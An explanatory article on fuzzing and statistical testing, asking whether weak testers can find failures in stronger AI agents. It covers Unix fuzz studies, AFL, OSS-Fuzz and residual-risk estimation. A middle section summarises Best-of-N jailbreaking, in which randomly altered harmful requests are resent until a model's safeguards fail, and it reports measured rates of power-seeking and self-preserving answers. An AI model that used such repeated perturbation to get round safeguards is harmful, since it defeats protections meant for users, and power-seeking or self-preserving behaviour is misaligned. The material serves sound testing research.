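# Can Weak Testers Reliably Find Failures in Much Stronger AI Agents?

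## What weaker and stronger mean, and how fuzzing works

Fuzzing is a method of testing software in which a computer runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and checks for failures. It grew out of a 1988 student project that fed random characters to ordinary programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) lists Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the companies that fuzz their own products. Fuzzers have almost no knowledge of the programs they break. For example, a fuzzer can crash a text editor without being able to edit text.

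AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by taking actions such as moves in a game or calls to software tools. They make this oddity more pressing because some of them now do work that the people and systems testing them could not do. Such a tester can still be useful, because it only has to make the target (the program or agent under test) fail once, while the target has to do well every time. Suppose a target handles 999 of every 1,000 inputs correctly. A tester with no skill at the task will almost certainly hit a failure if it tries 10,000 inputs chosen at random from the same set, though it may not notice the failure.

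### Four ways of being weaker

A tester may be weaker in general ability, which broad benchmarks try to measure. It may have little computing power, and so run few tests. It may have access to only a small part of what goes on inside the target. Or it may lack knowledge of the target's domain.

A tester can easily be weak in some of these ways and strong in others. Imagine a bank that uses an agent to decide loan applications, and two testers. One is a small language model that the bank's engineers run on their own servers. It scores far below the agent on every general benchmark and knows little about lending, but it can submit a million applications and read the agent's internal records. The other is a retired loan officer with a laptop, who knows lending law better than the agent does but submits perhaps thirty applications a day and sees only the decisions. Saying only that a weak tester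 broke a strong agent therefore leaves out the interesting part, which is the kind of weakness that turned out not to matter.

A tester can in principle buy computing power, negotiate for access and hire experts. General ability differs from these three because no one can hire a tester more capable than the target when the target is already the most capable system available.

### The fuzzing loop

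Take a program that opens photographs. A typical fuzzer tests it by going round the following loop.

1. **Choose a starting input.** The fuzzer holds a pool of ordinary valid files, called seeds, and picks one, say a small holiday photograph.
2. **Alter it.** It flips a few bits at random, so that the result is almost a valid photograph.
3. **Run the target** on the altered file.
4. **Apply the oracle**, the procedure that decides whether the run was a failure. The simplest oracle asks whether the program crashed.
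5. **Keep or discard the input.** If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the file so that a programmer can reproduce the fault. If the program survived but did something new, the file joins the pool as a seed for later rounds. Many fuzzers judge newness by coverage, a record of which parts of the target's code the tests have exercised. Otherwise the file goes in the bin, and the loop starts again.

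Some fuzzers leave steps out. The earliest ones generated each input from scratch, without seeds or a pool. Others build inputs from a grammar, a set of rules that produces only inputs of a valid form.

No step in the loop requires the ability to do the target's job. The loop does need many test runs, but these take little compute when the target is a small program. Böhme (2018) reports in *STADS* that Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion test inputs a day for some 50 open-source projects. Manès and colleagues define fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond the inputs its developers expected. A fuzzer therefore mostly tests how well the developers anticipated strange cases, and much less how well the program does its normal work. This is a large part of why an ignorant tester can succeed.

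A little domain knowledge at the right point can save a fuzzer a lot of random searching. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 papers on human involvement in fuzzing and describes where automated fuzzers typically get stuck. For example, they struggle with input formats whose rules tie several messages together, because random changes produce almost nothing but invalid inputs. They also struggle to reach faults that appear only when an input meets several conditions. An expert who knows the format can write one input that gets past the obstacle, then let the fuzzer resume the search.

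### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much the tester can learn from each run depends on its access to the target. With black-box access, it sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as code coverage. With white-box access, the tester can examine everything inside the target and work out which inputs would reach a chosen part of it. More access is not always better, because it can slow testing. Manès and colleagues note that white-box analysis usually takes far more computation per test, and that grey-box fuzzers use rough information so they can try more inputs.

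The same terms apply to AI models but mean different things. In Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a black-box tester can query the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. A grey-box tester also gets limited internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. A white-box tester can see all the internal activity and retrain the model. The paper treats information about the model and time to test it separately from access, and finds that outside evaluators have too little of all three. They often have only black-box access, and days to test when they would need weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, two specialist testing bodies, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These testers have plenty of domain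 knowledge but are weak in access.

### Random characters against Unix

People knew that crude input could break good programs before the word "fuzzing" existed. In a post to a Unix history mailing list, McVoy (2022) quotes Douglas McIlroy's recollection of a demonstration by Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix. Ritchie fed a single line of 2,000 characters to every program in the system's main directory, and many crashed. McIlroy recalls that nobody was surprised and nobody fixed the programs, because no real input was supposed to look like that.

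Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin-Madison was working from home over a telephone line during a storm when the rain put stray characters on the line, which crashed programs he was using. He offered the problem as a project in his graduate class in autumn 1988. Three teams tried it and one succeeded, according to the university's *Intro Fuzz Testing*.

*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989; published in a journal in 1990) describes a test of 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of Unix, though the team tested only one utility on one of those versions. A program called fuzz generated streams of up to 100,000 random characters, with or without control characters, and scripts fed them to the utilities. The oracle detected only crashes and hangs, so a program that ended normally passed even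 if its output was wrong.

Three decades later, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) repeated the exercise on three modern systems in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, using updated versions of the same tools and the same oracle.

| Study | System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | VAX (BSD Unix) | 85 | 25 | 29.4% |
| 1990 | Sun | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| 1990 | HP | 75 | 25 | 33.3% |
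| 1990 | Xenix | 55 | 16 | 29.1% |
| 1990 | IBM AIX | 49 | 12 | 24.5% |
| 1990 | Sequent | 73 | 19 | 26.0% |
| 2020 | Linux | 74 | 9 | 12% |
| 2020 | macOS | 76 | 12 | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 78 | 15 | 19% |

AIX was a commercial product that its maker had already tested, yet it did barely better than the others. The most common causes of failure were ordinary programming mistakes, such as a loop that copied characters into a fixed amount of memory without checking whether they would fit.

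The 2020 rates are lower than those of 1990 but higher than Miller's results of 9% for Linux in 1995 and 7% for macOS in 2006. The increase may reflect larger test files rather than worse software. The largest files in 2020 were about a thousand times larger than before, and three of the nine Linux failures needed inputs bigger than any in the earlier studies. Without those three, the Linux rate is 8%, close to the 1995 rate. *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018), a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that the original tools made only about 2% of 81 utilities fail on a recent version of Linux. A failure rate depends on both the tester and the target, and a somewhat better-equipped tester can raise it severalfold.

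Still, a method that had been well known in the field for thirty years kept finding faults, some of which had been in the code since 1994. More complex programs also failed in new ways. Miller and colleagues found a kind of failure that their earlier studies had not listed, in which one long loop had so many conditions that an unusual sequence of inputs left it in a state the programmers had not planned for.

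### Three readings of "reliably"

Someone who says that a tester reliably finds failures may mean any of three things:

- The tester will find **at least one failure**, if there are any.
- It will find **most kinds of failure**.
- When it finds nothing more, that result supports **a bound on the residual risk**, the probability of failure that remains possible after testing.

A critic needs only one failure to show that an agent is unsafe. A developer trying to fix the agent needs to find most of the kinds of failure, and whoever decides whether to release it needs a bound on its failures.

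The 1990 study did very well at finding single failures, but the researchers wrote that they could not even estimate how many bugs remained in any given program. Many computer scientists thought that no amount of testing could do better. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Edsger Dijkstra argued that debugging is an inadequate way to make programs correct, and that programmers must prove them correct instead.

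Böhme offers a partial solution borrowed from ecology. A biologist who samples insects in a rainforest never sees every species, but can estimate from the sample how likely the next insect is to belong to a new one. If many species have turned up exactly once, there are probably many more to find, but if the same ones keep turning up, the survey is nearly complete. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species, and uses the probability that the next input reveals a new kind of behaviour as a measure of residual risk. The estimates were reasonably accurate when Böhme fuzzed six programs for a combined 8.2 months.

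The bound covers only failures that this fuzzer would produce and this oracle would recognise, which is an important limit for weak testers. A tester that draws inputs differently may find, within an hour, failures that this fuzzer would never have reached, and the estimate does not account for them.

### What changes when the target is an agent

An agent may give different results on the same task, unlike the photograph program, which gives the same result each time it opens the same file. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks: general assistant work and simulated customer service. They ran each model five times on each task and switched off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the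 five attempts that succeeded. A model that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04.

Consistency was low in every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in overall reliability. This is encouraging for a weak tester, which may find a failure just by asking again, although the study looked at ordinary variation and did not try to attack the models. But inconsistency also makes the last step of the fuzzing loop less reliable, because a saved input reproduces the fault only some of the time. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers may be unable to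 tell whether such a failure reflects a real defect or an accident of sampling.

Runs are also long. Huo and colleagues note that an agent fixing a fault in a software project often takes more than 40 steps, and that a misunderstanding in the first step may show only at the end. Each test therefore takes far longer than opening a photograph, so fewer tests can be run, and fuzzing depends on running many.

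An agent's input is usually ordinary language, so flipping random bits in a request mostly produces misspellings. It is more useful to reword the request while keeping its meaning, as Rabanser and colleagues did with five paraphrases of every task. Many models were sensitive to the rewording, though to very different degrees, and the newest were modestly better overall. Most models coped well when the researchers made their software tools fail at random. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, although it is much weaker than several of the models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Rewording a task without changing its meaning takes much less ability than carrying it out.

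When testers move from ordinary software to agents, their greatest loss is the crash as a clear sign of failure. Identifying failures took some judgement even with Unix utilities. In 2020, researchers counted one calculator program as hung, but it turned out to finish after six hours. An agent that fails, though, usually carries on and reports a result that may look fine. Several different answers are often acceptable, so testers have no single correct output to compare it with. Where they do have an answer key, the key may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service test with 50 airline tasks, and had to drop 24 of them after other researchers found errors such as false answers and ambiguous instructions. There is also no settled way to decide when an agent has been tested enough. Developers of ordinary software can at least count the lines of code their tests have run, but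 Huo and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for agents, and describe teams that judge this project by project.

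## How far random testing gets

The simplest tester draws its inputs at random and doesn't use earlier results to choose later tests. Its chance of finding a failure depends on how many tests it can run and on its hit rate, the probability that a single test drawn from a specified distribution produces a failure.

### The chance of at least one failure

A test with hit rate *p* misses with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* such tests are independent, they all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

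If one random input in 10,000 triggers a fault, a tester has a 1% chance of finding it within 100 tests and a 10% chance within 1,000. After 10,000 tests, the chance is still only 63%. It takes about 30,000 tests to reach 95% and about 46,000 to reach 99%.

The formula does not include the target's ability, but a more capable target usually fails less often, which lowers *p*. When *p* halves, the tester needs twice as many tests for the same chance of success. A weak tester can therefore keep up with an improving target as long as it can add tests as fast as failures become rarer. If the tester never produces the kind of input that triggers the fault, *p* is zero and extra tests don't help.

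The oracle matters too. If it recognises only one failure in ten, the useful hit rate falls tenfold.

### What a trial costs

In a talk for Never Work in Theory, an event about software engineering research, Böhme described a toy program that crashes on exactly one four-character input. Each character can take 256 values, so a random tester needs about 4 billion tries on average. A white-box tool that works through the program's five possible paths needs about three. But Böhme's machine could generate 4 billion inputs in 6.3 seconds, and a hundred machines would take 63 milliseconds. If the white-box tool spends too long on each input, random testing finds the bug first.

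Random testing loses most of this advantage with agents, because a run can take minutes and costs money. The table shows how many tests are needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure. It assumes that the program handles 1,000 inputs a second, and that each agent run takes five minutes and costs one dollar.

| Hit rate | Tests needed | Time for the program | Time and cost for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
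| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.3 seconds | 25 hours, $300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 seconds | 104 days, $30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 50 minutes | 29 years, $3 million |

Running many copies of the agent at once takes less time but costs the same. A tester with $10,000 has a good chance of finding faults that occur about once in 3,000 runs. On the small program, a day of fuzzing can find faults that occur about once in 29 million runs.

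### Why new bugs cost more than old ones

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured what extra computing power buys. They fuzzed almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time:

- **263 programs from Google's service for open-source projects.** They ran LibFuzzer, a fuzzer developed at Google, on each program for six hours and repeated this four times.
- **25 programs from a Google test suite**, each with at least one known vulnerability. LibFuzzer ran on these for six hours, twenty times over.
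- **Six other open-source programs**, including a video library and a network analyser. Here they used a second fuzzer, AFL, for 96 hours and repeated each run ten times, except that they let it run on one program for 90 days.

Both fuzzers are grey-box tools. For the largest group, Böhme and Falk chose programs that could run more than 1,000 times a second. They threw away the programs' starting files because fuzzing from those files had often stopped making progress almost immediately.

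They simulated extra machines by dividing the times recorded in each run by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if a faster system had produced the same inputs. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do worse. In a preliminary trial, 32 grey-box fuzzers that did not share discoveries gained little more from running in parallel than 32 black-box ones.

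Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. One machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of vulnerabilities in the test suite, and 512 machines would need less than a minute. This follows almost directly from how Böhme and Falk scaled their data, so it is more a calculation than an empirical finding.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same small number of new vulnerabilities, so finding new bugs at a steady rate needs exponentially more machines. In the test suite, a straight line between new vulnerabilities and the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. Crashes and code coverage followed the same pattern in the largest group. Three of the six AFL programs did worse than this line predicted, and on the network analyser 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. The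 program that AFL fuzzed for 90 days was an exception. Its coverage grew steadily, then at a different rate, which suggests that early progress in a run can be a poor guide to later progress.

Böhme and Falk use a thought experiment to illustrate how many machines it takes to find more bugs. Google's 25,000 machines stop finding bugs, so Google uses a hundred times as many for a month and finds five more. Once Google has fixed those five, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five others.

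This happens because bugs have very unequal hit rates. Suppose a program has six bugs, with hit rates of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in a million. Applying the formula to each bug and adding the results shows that a tester can expect to find 2.7 bugs in 1,000 tests and 3.7 in 10,000, so running ten times as many tests finds one more bug on average. If all six bugs had a hit rate of 1 in 1,000, the same increase would raise the expected number from 3.8 to almost six.

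Böhme and Falk found the same thing in simulations. With a thousand bugs whose hit rates varied widely, the number of new discoveries rose by a constant amount each time the number of machines doubled. With a single bug, the chance of discovery at first rose in proportion to the number of machines. They call their result an empirical law because it depends on hit rates varying this widely, which they infer from the shape of their data.

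Random testing is therefore very efficient for finding a single failure, since the tester can stop at the most common bug, but each further kind of failure takes more testing than the last. Several practitioners who commented on the results concluded that improving the fuzzer would help more than adding machines, since a better way of generating inputs can reduce the testing needed to find a hard bug by orders of magnitude.

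### One fuzzer against a crowd

Adding testers that search differently may also help. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled the rate of new discoveries as *C* × *n*^(−α), where *C* is the starting rate and a higher α means discoveries dry up faster. Drawing on earlier experiments, they put α between 2 and 4 for a black-box fuzzer that alters existing files. α was about 0.4 for the participants, as a group, in a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

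The total number of discoveries levels off if α is above 1 and keeps growing, for as long as the model holds, if α is below 1. Böhme and Falk's law, in which each doubling yields the same number of new bugs, corresponds to an α of exactly 1.

Lohn and Jackson estimated that the fuzzer starts by finding about 86 vulnerabilities a week and the crowd about 6. If α is 3 for the fuzzer, the crowd is finding more per week than the fuzzer within three weeks, and after about four months it has found more in total than the fuzzer ever will.

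The exact dates mean little, because the estimates come from different programs. We also can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference is due to the crowd's variety and how much to its members' skill. But variety plausibly explains part of it, since one person may easily find a bug that another person's habits would almost never trigger. If so, ten different weak testers may find more bugs than ten copies of one.

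### Targets that answer differently each time

Because a language model may answer the same request differently each time, repeating a test is itself a way of searching.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed how much random testing can achieve. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The researchers made small random changes to the characters in 159 harmful requests from a public benchmark and sent the model up to 10,000 altered versions of each, stopping at the first success. GPT-4o acted as the oracle, and people then checked every reply it flagged. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one version worked.

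| Model | One unaltered request | 100 altered versions | 10,000 altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 41% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | not given | 50% |

The models are from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The tester needed to know very little. It had black-box access and made its changes blindly, although people had written the requests and checked the results. Running 100 versions on GPT-4o cost $9, far less per test than a long agent run.

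Most of the gain came from altering the input. With 500 tries on text, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same request repeated word for word. When Hughes and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness in the models' replies, success rates on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

The successes were hard to reproduce. When the researchers resent successful inputs 100 times with the usual randomness, the inputs worked between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers found no pattern that distinguished the versions that worked.

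Repetition helps only if each attempt can turn out differently. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this requires either random changes to the input or some randomness in the target or its defences. Sending a fixed input 10,000 times to a target that always gives the same reply amounts to one test. To check for this, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the attempts were independent, but a ratio near zero shows that they were largely wasted.

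Hughes and colleagues also fitted a power law to predict success rates from smaller samples. Under this law, the negative logarithm of the attack success rate falls as a fixed power of the number of attempts. Using the first 1,000 attempts on text, they predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

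A later model, presented by Biroli (2026) in *Escaping Alignment*, may explain this. Biroli argues that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, so success does not follow a clean power law. In the model, each request has its own level of difficulty and a few are far harder than the rest, the same unevenness that makes new software bugs take so many tests to find. The share of requests for which every attempt has failed then falls faster and faster, so a fixed power law fitted to early attempts will underestimate the eventual success rate.

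Biroli's model, fitted to 100 altered versions of each request, predicted success rates at 10,000 versions. This saved little work because most of the results used 300 replies to each version. The evidence comes from five small open models, and most of it involves changing their internal representation of the text, which an outside tester can't do.

### Forecasting behaviours too rare to see

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what would happen at the larger scale. They call the chance that a request gets an unsafe reply its elicitation probability. A request that got a safe reply in testing may still have had a 1 in 500 chance of an unsafe one, so measuring this probability is useful to the developer even when every test has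 passed.

Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test request.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts a line of this kind under fairly general conditions.
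4. Extend the line to estimate the worst request among, say, 90,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on 100,000 machine-written requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts of the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Low forecasts are riskier than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

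The method also worked for estimating how often a model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The errors were smaller there, though a model's choice between two set answers may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

Many low-risk requests can together pose more danger than the single worst one. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 63%.

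Jones and colleagues imagined a tester with a fixed budget who could have Claude 3.5 Haiku write many requests, or have the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet write fewer at 10 to 100 times the price. In one case, Sonnet's requests were more dangerous than an equal number of Haiku's, but ten times as many from Haiku did better. Across 223 settings, forecasts from small pilot samples picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often right. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. A cheaper, weaker tester can therefore beat a stronger one by writing more requests, but small pilot samples are only sometimes enough to predict when.

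The forecasts need more access to the model or more computing than a pass-or-fail test does. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which requires grey-box access. Without those probabilities, they had to sample at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests. They suggest that importance sampling, which concentrates tests where failures are likely and then corrects for the uneven sampling, could reduce the computing needed. The forecasts also rest on only ten scores, and Jones and colleagues checked them only up to a thousand times the original sample size.

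### What a run without failures shows

Testers often see no failures at all. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of passing all 1,000 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large *n* the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

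An agent that handles a million tasks a day could fail 3,000 times a day and still meet a limit of 0.3%. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that a fuzzer that finds nothing, however long it runs, gives no confidence that a program has no vulnerabilities. The rule of three is compatible with this because it only limits how often failures occur and never rules them out.

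The upper bound on the failure rate is also valid only if the tests are independent, and repeated runs of the same task may not be. Suppose a tester runs an agent 20 times on each of 50 tasks and sees no failures. If failures depend mainly on the task, the tester has run only about 50 independent tests, and the upper bound is closer to 6% than to the 0.3% that 1,000 independent tests would give.

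### Estimating what remains unseen

The rule of three uses only the number of clean tests. A tester who also records what the target did in each test can use more of the evidence. Böhme's comparison between program behaviours and insect species relies on a wartime method for using these records.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains how Alan Turing came to the Good–Turing estimate while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators chose three-letter sequences from a book as part of the key, and favoured some over others. Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a sequence the codebreakers had not yet seen. He and a colleague, I. J. Good, estimated this probability as *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of messages so far and *f*₁ is the number of sequences seen exactly once. Good published the analysis in 1953.

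The estimate works because each of the *n* messages can be treated as a new one and compared with the others. A message's sequence is new exactly when that sequence appears only once in the whole collection. This is true of *f*₁ of the *n* messages, so *f*₁/*n* is a good estimate of the chance that another message will bring a new sequence.

The Fuzzing Book simulates a simplified version with 17,576 possible sequences. After 2,000 messages, 1,009 different sequences had appeared, 802 of them only once. The estimate is therefore 802/2,000, or 0.401. In a check on another 1,000 messages, 41.2% had a sequence that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

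In fuzzing, the "sequence" can be the path an input takes through the program. An unseen bug is one kind of new behaviour, so the chance that the next test reveals one can't exceed the chance that it reveals anything new. With an agent, testers must first decide which differences between two long runs matter, and a crude scheme could group a dangerous run with a harmless one.

Counting too finely can also distort the estimate. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example of a test that enters a rarely visited part of a program and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code at once. Dividing the number of pieces seen only once by the number of tests makes the estimate jump from 0.04 to 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1. When they instead count the tests that reach at least one such piece, the estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03.

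On eight real programs, this change cut the typical error in estimating the chance of new behaviour to a fifth of its previous size. Lee and Böhme found that the estimates for four programs were still roughly 40 to 350 times the actual chance of finding a bug. Overestimating this chance wastes testing time but does not make a program look safer than it is.

### Steered tests and real use

Steering can reverse the direction of the error. A grey-box fuzzer builds on inputs that reached new code, so its hit rate for a nearby bug rises during the run, whereas the Good–Turing estimate assumes that hit rates stay the same. Böhme's first trials used AFL, which steers in this way, and the estimates looked reasonably accurate. But Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing substantially understate the risk in steered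 runs. An engineer who trusts them may stop a run that would have to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted level of risk.

Later corrections have not solved the problem. Lee and Böhme tried three estimators made for steered fuzzing on the same eight programs. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by more than 2,000 on average. The other two were typically too high, by factors of about 30 and 70. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues discuss the simpler policy of stopping once the fuzzer finds new code too slowly, for example fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. This limits the resources used, but a fuzzer can slow down either because little is left to find or because it is stuck.

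The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for inputs drawn the way the tester draws them, so even a perfectly blind tester can give a misleading result if real users' inputs are distributed differently. Suppose the bank's loan agent always fails on applications from people with two surnames. These make up one in 100 real applications but only one in a million of the tester's random ones. A run of 1,000 tests will almost certainly find no failures, and the rule of three will then give an upper bound of 0.3%, even though the agent will fail on at least 1% of real applications.

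Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same limitation, since they assume that later requests resemble the test requests. The researchers note that users may use a model in new ways, and that attackers may change their requests in response to what the model does. An attacker who has found one application that fools the loan agent can submit it every time, even if a random tester would rarely have produced it.

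## Steering the search by coverage

Random testing becomes far more powerful when the fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code and builds later tests from them. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) is the best known of these coverage-guided fuzzers, and most modern fuzzers work similarly.

### How AFL uses coverage

AFL first instruments the target by adding a few instructions at every point where the program can branch. *Technical Details*, an old description of AFL that the developers of its successor, AFL++, still publish, explains how these instructions work. Every block of code gets a random number. Whenever the program moves from one block to another, a move called an edge, the added instructions combine the two blocks' numbers and add one to the matching entry in a small table. After the run, the table shows which edges the program took and roughly how often it took each one.

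Edges carry more information than blocks. A run through blocks A, B, C, D and E visits the same blocks as a run through A, B, D, C and E, but three of its four edges are different. This is useful because vulnerabilities come more often from an unexpected move between two states than from reaching a new piece of code.

AFL sorts the number of times a run used each edge into eight groups: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It treats it as new behaviour when a block that normally runs once runs twice, but ignores the difference when a loop runs 48 times instead of 47.

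AFL alters its seeds with almost no attempt to work out which change would reach which code. It flips bits one after another, adds and subtracts small integers, inserts numbers that often cause trouble, and later combines random changes or splices two files together. If an altered file uses a new edge, or moves an edge into a new count group, AFL adds it to the pool alongside its parent.

AFL's developer measured how much this helps in two experiments on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to text files. In one, the only seed was a dummy text file. In the other, the seed was a valid list of changes, and AFL could make only simple alterations that didn't change the file's length.

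| Guidance | Edges reached from a dummy file | Edges reached from a valid file |
|---|---|---|
| Seed alone, unaltered | 163 | 717 |
| None (blind fuzzing) | 265 | 1,409 |
| New blocks | 1,130 | 1,649 |
| New edges | 2,070 | 1,734 |
| New edges and counts (AFL) | 2,597 | 2,040 |

AFL reached almost ten times as many edges as blind fuzzing when starting from the dummy file, but only 1.4 times as many when starting from the valid file. A good seed plausibly provides much of the coverage that would otherwise depend on feedback, although the two experiments differ in more than the seed. In the second experiment, the full AFL method found one crash and the other methods found none.

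A fuzzer also has to decide how many tests to make from each seed. In *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017) call this number the seed's energy and observe that AFL wastes much of it because most tests take the same few paths. In their example, the program being tested is a library that reads images. If the fuzzer alters a valid image, the library might accept one in ten of the results as valid, but if the fuzzer alters an image that was already invalid, the library might accept only one in 100,000.

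Their version, AFLFast, makes few tests from a seed at first and exponentially more each time it returns to that seed, up to a limit. It also makes fewer tests from seeds whose path many tests have already taken. In 24-hour runs on a set of programming tools, AFLFast exposed six vulnerabilities about seven times as fast as AFL did. It also exposed three more that AFL missed in all eight of its runs. Böhme and colleagues had not changed how AFL alters files, so they expected AFL to find those three too if it ran longer.

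### The four-byte example

The toy program that crashes on exactly one four-character input shows why feedback is so powerful. In the version in slides on the AFLFast paper, the program checks the four characters in order, moving to the next only if the current one is right.

A blind tester must get all four characters right at once, which takes 256⁴ guesses on average, or about 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find them one at a time. When it gets the first character right, the program enters a branch that no earlier test had entered, so the fuzzer keeps that input and moves on to the second character. Each character takes 256 guesses on average, so all four take 1,024.

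That leaves out the choice of which character to change. A fuzzer that picks one of the four positions at random changes the right one only a quarter of the time, so each stage takes 1,024 guesses and the whole search takes 4,096, which matches the slides' figure of 2¹². The blind search needs about a million times as many.

The advantage of guided search grows quickly with input length. For *k* characters, a blind search needs 256ᵏ guesses and a guided one needs 256 × *k*, again ignoring the choice of position. For eight characters, a guided search would need 2,048 guesses, while a blind search would take more than 850 years on Böhme's machine, which could make the four-character guesses in seconds.

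In general, partial feedback turns one very improbable step into several fairly probable ones. The tester needs only a sign that one wrong answer is closer than another to the right one, and doesn't have to know the right answer or what the program is for. Researchers use the same idea when they train an adversary against easier opponents before the real one.

Coverage can guide the search only if partial progress changes the program's path. If the toy program compared all four characters in a single operation, an input with three right characters would take the same branch as one with none, and the fuzzer would again be guessing among 4.3 billion possibilities. AFL partly solves this by looking for runs of bytes in a seed where flipping any one byte changes the program's path in the same way, which suggests that the program is comparing the run with a fixed value. It then tries inserting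 the whole run elsewhere. This helps only if a seed already contains the value.

### The record of OSS-Fuzz

OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, has run coverage-guided fuzzers since 2016. Five months after launch, it had found just over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, according to the Google Testing Blog. By May 2025, it had helped developers find and fix more than 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,320 projects in the service in August 2025.

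Most of these bugs would not let an attacker take over a computer. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 of them from 316 projects. About half mainly made a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Only 2% made a program write outside the memory set aside for it, which can let an attacker run their own code.

About 11% of the bugs that the service checked for this were "fuzz blockers", which occur so often that tests rarely reach the code beyond them. A tester who keeps finding the same failure may therefore have to wait for a fix before learning anything else about the target. Of all the bugs, 13% were flaky, meaning that the saved input didn't reliably reproduce them, and developers had left 86% of these unfixed. Agents fail inconsistently far more often than ordinary programs do, so many of the failures that testers report in them may also go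 unfixed.

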